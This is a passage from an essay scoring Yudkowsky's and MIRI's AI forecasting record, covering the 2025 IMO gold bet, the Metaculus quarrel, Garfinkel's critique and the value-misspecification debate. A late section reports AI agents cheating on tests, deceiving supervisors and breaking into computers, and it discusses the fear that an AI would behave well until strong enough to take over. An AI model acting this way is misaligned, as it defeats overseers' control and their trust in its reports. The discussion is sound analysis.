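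These numbers imply quite specific beliefs. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. Going from 30% to 50% multiplies them by about 2.3. Since Christiano gave gold 8% overall, Bayes' rule says that his chance of gold in a world heading for a hard takeoff was

0.5 × 0.08 / 0.3 ≈ 13%,

and about 6% in any other world. So he thought gold was unlikely either way but about twice as likely if Yudkowsky was right about takeoff. By the same numbers, four years without gold would have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30% to about 28%.

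He also expected the result to teach him little about his main disagreements with Yudkowsky. He believed they were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result wouldn't provide much evidence about the deep nature of intelligence. It wouldn't test whether extrapolating trends works, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. It also wouldn't test his claim that progress is gradual in crowded fields that attract a lot of money, because few people had been working on theorem proving and it had little commercial value.

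He had said he would move in the same direction, but by less, if AI won gold in some years but not others and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is what happened in 2025, so the full jumps to 40% and 50% don't apply.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, with the market at 45%, Christiano looked back at his forecast on Manifold. He thought his first guesses were a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks are in a field one knows well. He also thought the forecast was more likely to be one of his bad ones because Yudkowsky had picked it as the one he most disagreed with, and that wanting to be consistent had then kept his final number too low. But he didn't think this was the main explanation, because public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he had expected. This is consistent with his 8% forecast, since giving gold an 8% chance means expecting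 it only if progress is in roughly the top 8% of possibilities.

His remarks also show that he had mainly worried about a conventional theorem prover winning gold in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. He expected such a program to manage the easier problems, geometry, and certain types of algebra and number theory, which he thought would suffice for gold in 10–20% of years. This describes DeepMind's silver-medal result in 2024 quite well. But in 2025 the cutoff was 35, and general language models reached it by writing proofs in English.

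This probably makes the result stronger evidence for transformative AI than Christiano had allowed for. A language model that can reason coherently for hours is much closer to a system that can do most jobs than a program that can only prove theorems in Lean. Some mathematicians were cautious at the time. Kevin Buzzard, who had won IMO gold as a student, said that when he arrived at Cambridge he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there, and that it was unclear whether machines would get any further. But within about a year, AI was solving research problems that had been open for decades.

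The result is weaker evidence for a hard takeoff. OpenAI's researchers said that it surprised many of their colleagues and came from an idea few people believed in, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of progress. But the scores rose in steps, from two IMO problems in early 2022 to silver in 2024 and gold in 2025. Wei said models had progressed from problems that take the best humans a few seconds, to ones that take one minute, then ten minutes, and then to IMO problems, which take about 100 minutes. That trend closely fits Christiano's picture of gradual progress. One reader who returned to the bet's original post after the contest admitted losing track of which views of AI the disagreement was supposed to test.

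### Whether the 2025 problems were too easy

Some of the surprise in July 2025 came from the difficulty of the exam problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder than any AI had solved. The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An IMO exam usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, five of the six were rated 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000. The other was rated 50, a level Chen calls "brutal" and had given to only two other problems from that period.

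Two months before the contest, Google had reported that Deep Think solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, solved the 2025 IMO's problem 3 in one set of tests and came close on two others. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, so by this measure the 2025 gold was less impressive mathematically than the 2024 silver.

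Epoch AI's account of the proofs supports the same conclusion. Problem 3 is about functions with a certain divisibility property, and trying the obvious substitutions is enough to solve it. Problem 1 is about covering a triangle of dots with lines. The models needed paragraphs of algebra to show that removing one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, which a human can see at a glance. Problem 6 is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The natural guess is 4048, but the right answer is 2112, which no language model found.

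This supports the claims Christiano had been confident about, that machines would fail at hard combinatorics and that gold might come in a lucky year. Both were true of 2025. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, had made a similar forecast before the contest. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, with nearly all of that probability coming from cases where the exam had at most one hard combinatorics problem.

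Yudkowsky should keep the bit despite this. Christiano chose to bet on gold after studying how much the papers vary, and his 8% was supposed to include the chance of an easy one. Christiano had also been lucky in 2024, when the paper contained two combinatorics problems and DeepMind's systems fell one point short of gold, though even with that point they would have had to work much faster.

Epoch AI also credits the models with an advance in reliability. Each could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. Nobody can check a proof in English automatically, so the models had to judge whether an argument was good enough to submit. Christiano had assumed in 2021 that the most likely winner would be a formal theorem prover, in which a computer checks every step. He had not expected language models to become this reliable by 2025, and we can't tell from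 Yudkowsky's 16% whether he had.

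## How critics and defenders have scored the record

The Olympiad bet gave Yudkowsky one bit of credit, but it settled three years after the two best-known criticisms of his record appeared in mid-2022. His critics and defenders mostly had to judge him on statements without probabilities.

### The quarrel over Metaculus

In April 2022 the median forecast on a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI moved about five years closer. The question was when a single system would be able to do several different things, including holding a conversation and playing a video game. Yudkowsky commented that a slightly better Bayesian spends life watching other people update in "excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether Metaculus should forecast what its own forecast would be in three years. On 12 May DeepMind announced Gato, one neural network that could chat, play Atari games and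 control a robot arm, and the median moved closer again by about as much. Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't updated at all.

The jibe rests on a sound principle. If an outsider can reliably tell which way a forecast will move next, something is wrong with the forecast. For example, if Ana gives the tram a 30% chance of opening on time but expects next week's news to raise her estimate to 50%, she should raise it now.

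In response, Jotto wrote *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, complaining that Yudkowsky was belittling people who had published numbers anyone could score, on a question where he had published none. Jotto argued that if Yudkowsky thought their date was too late, he could have entered his own forecast on Metaculus and posted a screenshot. In Jotto's view, a forecasting record needs many unambiguous predictions, registered in advance with probabilities. Yudkowsky had also said that he came off better than Hanson in their 2008 debate, but Jotto called this an opinion formed after the fact.

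Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, thought one claim in the post was unfair. Jotto had originally written that Yudkowsky "claimed" a great forecasting record, but changed the word to "implied" after Kokotajlo said the quotations didn't show that. Kokotajlo said he too would call his AGI forecasts better than Metaculus's, but would not claim a better record, because he hardly had a record and expected to do worse than Metaculus on other subjects. He thought it reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over either him or Yudkowsky.

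Bensinger similarly argued that Yudkowsky had said Metaculus was wrong about one very difficult question, which a physicist could do without first beating Metaculus on everything else. He agreed that Yudkowsky deserved no public credit for a view he hadn't stated clearly beforehand. Christiano found this defence far too generous. Yudkowsky had told him that people who accept Christiano's kind of argument are the sort who get "caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3". Yudkowsky often made such remarks, and Christiano took them as claims to be a better forecaster than other people. The examples were odd, since Yudkowsky had bet against AlphaGo and made no known forecast of GPT-3.

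Yudkowsky himself replied to Jotto. In April he had asked what the forecast would be in three years' time, which implied that the median would move again, and it did within a month. He claimed this as "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one", and rebuked Jotto for leaving it out.

This reply persuaded few of the people who answered it. Eli Tyre pointed out that if the median hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten about it. Another commenter, artifex, objected that Metaculus medians vary so much that a five-year drop at some point in three years was likely anyway. Artifex gave an 80% chance of such a drop on the main AGI question, and also predicted a five-year rise. Both happened, as the median went from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September, and was March 2038 some time later.

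Yudkowsky still seems to have been right about the overall direction. By spring 2025, the end of his three-year window, the median forecast for AGI was in the early 2030s. If he had written in April 2022 that he was 80% sure the median would be before 2035 by then, he would have clearly outperformed a crowd of serious forecasters. But he wrote a rhetorical question instead, and nobody can calculate a score for that.

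It is also less obvious than he suggested that the forecasters were foolish. Kokotajlo thought Metaculus should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had published over the previous few years. David Johnston, one of the forecasters, replied that he had doubted anybody would bother to build a single system that handled both language and games, and had thought one might appear long after it became possible. Gato showed that a leading laboratory was interested, so he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. Somebody who already knew how good neural networks were could find Gato's technology unsurprising and still learn something from it about when the question would resolve.

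### Why he doesn't post numbers, and what else there is

A commenter called lc defended Yudkowsky's reluctance, arguing that if he publishes a date and is right, everyone will be dead and he will get no credit, but if he is wrong, people will use it to dismiss him as a crank and may stop listening a few years before the danger arrives. Another commenter, swarriner, replied that people already associate Yudkowsky's name with doom, so being vague makes his predictions harder to check without sparing him ridicule. Others said that Metaculus takes a lot of time and used to reward people just for taking part. That is a fair complaint about its points system, but the site also computes calibration, which doesn't depend on points.

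Commenters on Jotto's post collected the little they could find of Yudkowsky's record. Niplav noted that LessWrong's registry of bets listed two that Yudkowsky had lost and none that he had won. One was at even odds. In the other he staked 1 against Gwern's 20, so he needed only about a 4.8% chance of winning to break even. Both sides should expect him to lose a bet at those odds, so the loss is almost no evidence about his judgement. In his favour, Peter McCluskey knew of one attempt by Yudkowsky to time the stock market. He bought on 23 March 2020, the day it reached its low for the year. That was an excellent trade, but a single trade is weak evidence of skill.

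A third commenter, RHollerith, remembered Yudkowsky saying at a party in March 2005 that an AI beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress towards AGI. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's 2016 statement that he had named such a result in private. But RHollerith had never written it down before 2022, and Jotto asked how anyone would score "real progress".

Yudkowsky has since used Manifold, where traders questioned him about the Olympiad bet. A trading history is harder to cherry-pick than remembered remarks, but profit on Manifold doesn't measure calibration. Like any bet, each purchase only puts a limit on the probability he assigns. His total profit also depends on how much play money he stakes, how quickly he reacts to news and how many of his markets concern AI. Jotto suggests a better method for Metaculus, which would also work for Manifold. It compares the logarithmic scores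 of the forecaster's and the crowd's probabilities, taken at the same moment on the same questions. Yudkowsky would have to state probabilities as well as trade for this to work.

In a later review of Jotto's post, David Manheim agreed with its main point but thought it focused far too much on Yudkowsky. Hardly anyone who argues about AI risk has a substantial forecasting record, and most of the people who disagree with Yudkowsky don't have one either.

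### Garfinkel's six examples

Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* a month after Jotto's post. He argued that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers, and gave six examples of what he saw as Yudkowsky's poor judgement.

| Example | Period | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected nanotechnology by 2010 and feared it would cause extinction | Around 1999 | Forecast |
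| Expected his own team might well build AGI by about 2010 | Around 2001 | Forecast |
| Was confident that AI would advance suddenly, in one place and without much computing power | 2000s | Forecast without a date |
| Treated early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive | 2000s | Overconfidence in an argument |
| Relied on "coherence arguments" | 2016 | Overconfidence in an argument |
| Did not acknowledge his mixed record | Up to 2022 | Conduct |

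So only the last two examples date from 2016 or later, and neither is a forecast. A coherence argument starts from the fact that someone with inconsistent preferences can lose money through a cycle of trades. If you would pay a little to swap an apple for a pear, a pear for a plum, and a plum for an apple, a trader can repeat the cycle until you are broke. Yudkowsky used this in a 2016 talk to suggest that a powerful AI would act as if it were maximizing a consistent measure of value. Critics replied that almost any behaviour maximizes something, so the argument hardly narrows down what an AI will do. After reading the comments on his essay, Garfinkel accepted that there might be a more favourable interpretation of what Yudkowsky meant, and said he would add caveats or perhaps drop the example.

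The essay therefore contains very little about the period since 2016. The two clearest errors it cites are old forecasts that Yudkowsky has disowned, and many readers objected to their inclusion. One compared using the nanotechnology forecast to digging up somebody's silly high-school essay. Another noted that Yudkowsky boasted of being six years ahead of other people, which could be true even if he had been badly wrong twenty years earlier.

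Garfinkel answered that this was nothing like a high-school essay, because few people of about twenty decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then devote years of work to preventing it. He also found the old forecast "strikingly analogous" to the one Yudkowsky makes now, and therefore more relevant than a random youthful opinion. This is a good answer to the charge of irrelevance, but it doesn't establish how much weight the example should carry, since Garfinkel chose it knowing how it had turned out and what Yudkowsky believes today. He later conceded that his own essay hadn't done enough to support its overall claim, because he never worked out how to balance Yudkowsky's errors against the fact that Yudkowsky had thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone.

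Garfinkel and Ngo disagreed partly about what deference is for. Ngo worried that this way of scoring favours people who report a cautious average of everybody's opinions over people who report their own. Readers would then defer to people who were themselves deferring to others, and would overlook whoever had the ideas. Garfinkel replied that his readers had already accepted that AI risk was worth taking seriously. They now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%, and he argued that having original ideas doesn't make a person reliable about that.

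Garfinkel's third example concerns the 2008 debate with Hanson, which people have scored both for and against Yudkowsky. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Zack M. Davis recalled that Hanson had expected AI to learn from CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could learn from ordinary human writing, but the reverse happened with language models. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view had held up better overall, especially his expectation that general methods would beat specialised engineering. But the debate was about whether a small group could quickly take over the world, and Christiano thought the idea of nine people using AI to do so looked even crazier in 2022 than it had in 2008.

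Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3. Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against him. Both men deserve credit, but the exchange also shows how loosely such predictions can be scored, since Yudkowsky's admirers would presumably have cited a list of twelve names as a hit.

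One of Yudkowsky's defenders accused Jotto of a double standard for promoting Garfinkel's essay, whose examples don't meet Jotto's conditions for a forecasting record any better than Yudkowsky's claimed successes do. Jotto agreed that the essay contained no formal record, but said that if only formal scores counted, nobody could criticize a pundit who refuses to give any. That's true, but anyone who accepts Garfinkel's undated examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes also has to accept undated examples of his successes from his friends.

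### Did MIRI expect AI to misunderstand human values?

The longest argument about an undated claim began in October 2023. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, said that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful because it usually gives sensible answers to moral questions and does what people mean instead of what they literally typed.

Barnett thought MIRI had presented two problems as hard: specifying a function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and making an AI care about that function. He thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether the outcome is good. He explicitly said he was not accusing MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand people.

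Yudkowsky responded as if Barnett had. He wrote that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans approve of. He said that when MIRI wrote about the complexity of human values, it was "always in every instance" discussing how to get them into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. He compared GPT-4's moral knowledge to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be needed if the machine could be built but are no reason to be more hopeful about building it. Barnett replied that he hadn't made the argument Yudkowsky was answering.

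Both critics and defenders can find support in the texts that Barnett quotes from 2016 and 2017. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares wrote, "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, he used as an example the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. "I claim that as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic," Soares said. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. He thought the critical work was mostly in "designing an effective value learning process" and in connecting its result correctly to the part of the AI that chooses actions.

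MIRI's 2017 technical agenda is better evidence for Yudkowsky. It warns that building an AI clever enough to work out its operators' intentions is not enough, because the designers must also make it pursue them. It gives the analogy of people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasant but keep using contraception. In the same passage, it calls writing out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form "implausible if not impossible", and recommends building systems that learn them from data, as programs learn to recognise cats.

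"Always in every instance" is therefore too strong. Mickey's broom does care about its objective, in the sense that it pursues it relentlessly, but the objective is wrong, which is Barnett's first problem. MIRI had clearly stated the second problem years before GPT-4, so its researchers didn't invent it to escape embarrassment. And GPT-4 acquired its picture of human values by learning from data, roughly as the agenda recommended. Barnett can claim at most that this step was easier and came earlier than "no easy task" suggests.

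Some of MIRI's defenders wouldn't grant even that. They argue that Barnett describes the first problem as specifying a function that an AI can safely optimize, and a function can be good at everyday questions without being safe in that sense. A powerful AI would search for whatever outcome scores highest, and the search would tend to find strange cases where the function is mistaken. Asking GPT-4 how to get a woman in labour to hospital when the car has a flat tyre doesn't test this. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on the subject, about a genie who rescues your mother from a burning building in the wrong way, requires only the judgements that an ordinary person would make. A commenter suspected that by "human values" Barnett meant what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what people would want after a great deal of ideal reflection.

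Another reply was that a very short program could always have dialled a random phone number and asked whoever answered what was good, and nobody considered that progress on alignment. Barnett's supporters thought the comparison failed because a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and can't follow its reasoning, whereas engineers can build a language model into the system and consult it about every decision.

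None of the quoted passages has a date or a probability, so nobody can score them. The closest to a forecast concerns the order in which AI would gain abilities. In 2010 someone told Yudkowsky that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and he answered, "Well said." Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans at science in general. This miss is similar to the one on scaling. If either of them had written in 2016 that he was 80% sure no AI would discuss everyday ethics as well as an ordinary adult before AI could also do a scientist's job, the forecast would have failed by 2023.

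Soares recalls that in late 2021 or early 2022, some people from OpenAI, or perhaps Anthropic, suggested testing whether language models have trouble with ethical questions. He says he predicted that the models would find these no harder than other questions. If he remembers correctly, he was right. But GPT-3 had been out for more than a year by then, and the prediction has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's private remark about Go.

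Whether GPT-4 should have changed anyone's mind about alignment also depends on whether understanding a value is as separate from caring about it as Yudkowsky says. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the two are less separate than that, because developers can now train a model that already knows what honesty and helpfulness are, which makes these concepts likelier to shape its motives. Natural selection could not point human motives directly at genetic fitness, so the evolutionary comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares like to use may be misleading. This is a reason for some optimism, but a model that knows what honesty is may still not be honest.

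A year later Barnett regretted some careless wording and restated his point. He wrote that people on LessWrong around 2015 commonly expected an AI to follow its stated goal to a disastrous extreme, and that language models mostly don't behave like that.

### Misbehaviour by AI agents as a claimed hit

AI agents have since cheated on tests, deceived the people supervising them and broken into computers. Some of MIRI's defenders count this as a successful prediction.

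They have a reasonable case. MIRI argued for years that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and evade control. The details also fit MIRI's side of the argument with Barnett, because these systems often seem to know they are doing something their users don't want. In 2025, when METR asked OpenAI's o3 ten times whether one of its cheats was in line with the user's intentions, it answered no every time. Barnett had written in 2023 that he didn't expect near-future AIs to "fail dramatically" on the cauldron task or anything functionally similar. An agent that breaks the rules to get a higher score looks fairly similar, although he never defined "dramatically" or gave a date for "near-future".

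But many others expected misbehaviour too. Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would tend to seek resources and protect themselves, and in Christiano's gradual takeoff there would be years for visible failures before a catastrophe. MIRI's more distinctive fear was that a capable AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win. That view does not obviously predict clumsy misbehaviour that developers notice and write up. A defender can say that today's systems are still too weak to plan so carefully. That may be right, but then both good and bad behaviour would have fitted the theory.

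The hit would count only if someone at MIRI had published a forecast like this in, say, 2021: "There is a 70% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI agent at a leading company will break into another organisation's computers without anyone having told it to." This forecast has a deadline, can be checked by an outsider, and excludes the many experiments in which researchers deliberately trained or instructed a model to misbehave. But it would only test whether such a break-in happens at all. Companies run agents so many times that one break-in could occur even if agents nearly always obeyed, so a forecast of how dangerous they are would need to include how often break-ins happen.

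The score for a correct prediction would then depend on the opponent's forecast. The 70% forecast would score log₂(0.70/0.10) ≈ 2.8 bits against a sceptic who had said 10%, but only about 0.2 bits against another safety researcher who had said 60%. So recent AI misbehaviour may count strongly against people who thought AI would simply follow instructions, while providing hardly any reason to prefer MIRI's forecasts to Christiano's.

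### How MIRI explains its mistakes

Yudkowsky usually explains his errors by saying he wasn't bold enough. In his reply to Jotto, he admitted it was "not a good look" that he had understated his position compared with what happened, as he had several times before. This explanation fits AlphaGo and GPT-4, which both went further than he expected. It doesn't fully explain his doubt that larger language models would get so far, which was a mistake about which method would work as well as about speed. It also doesn't explain why MIRI was too hopeful about its own research in 2018.

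He gave a more general explanation in the argument with Barnett, where he wrote that MIRI had not expected GPT-4 and that "intermediate trajectories are harder to predict than endpoints". He and Soares make the same distinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the example that an ice cube dropped in hot water will predictably melt even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. On this view, being wrong about language models is little evidence about whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

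The distinction is real. An investor can be right that a share is overpriced without knowing when it will fall, as Elizabeth van Nostrand observed in a comment that Bensinger posted under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. But people are confident that ice will melt because they have often seen it happen, and nobody has seen a superintelligence arrive. MIRI's confidence about the endpoint comes from a theory of how intelligent systems work, so events that surprise people who hold the theory should count as evidence against it. Bensinger seems to accept this, since he called the early arrival of fluent language models an update to some of his and Yudkowsky's models of AI. He also agreed with van Nostrand that it is a mistake to give people credit for vague predictions that would have fitted any outcome.

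Uncertainty about the path is also a poor reason to give no numbers. One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that his beliefs may be too complicated to write down honestly as a probability distribution. Jotto replied that someone who is very unsure can publish a very wide distribution, which would score slightly worse than a narrower forecast that proved right and much better than one that proved wrong.

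When *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford found its central claims overconfident. He is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, and warned about the downsides of the shutdown they want. According to *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he still called the book "a much-needed missing piece" because he worries that people building AI are not paranoid enough.
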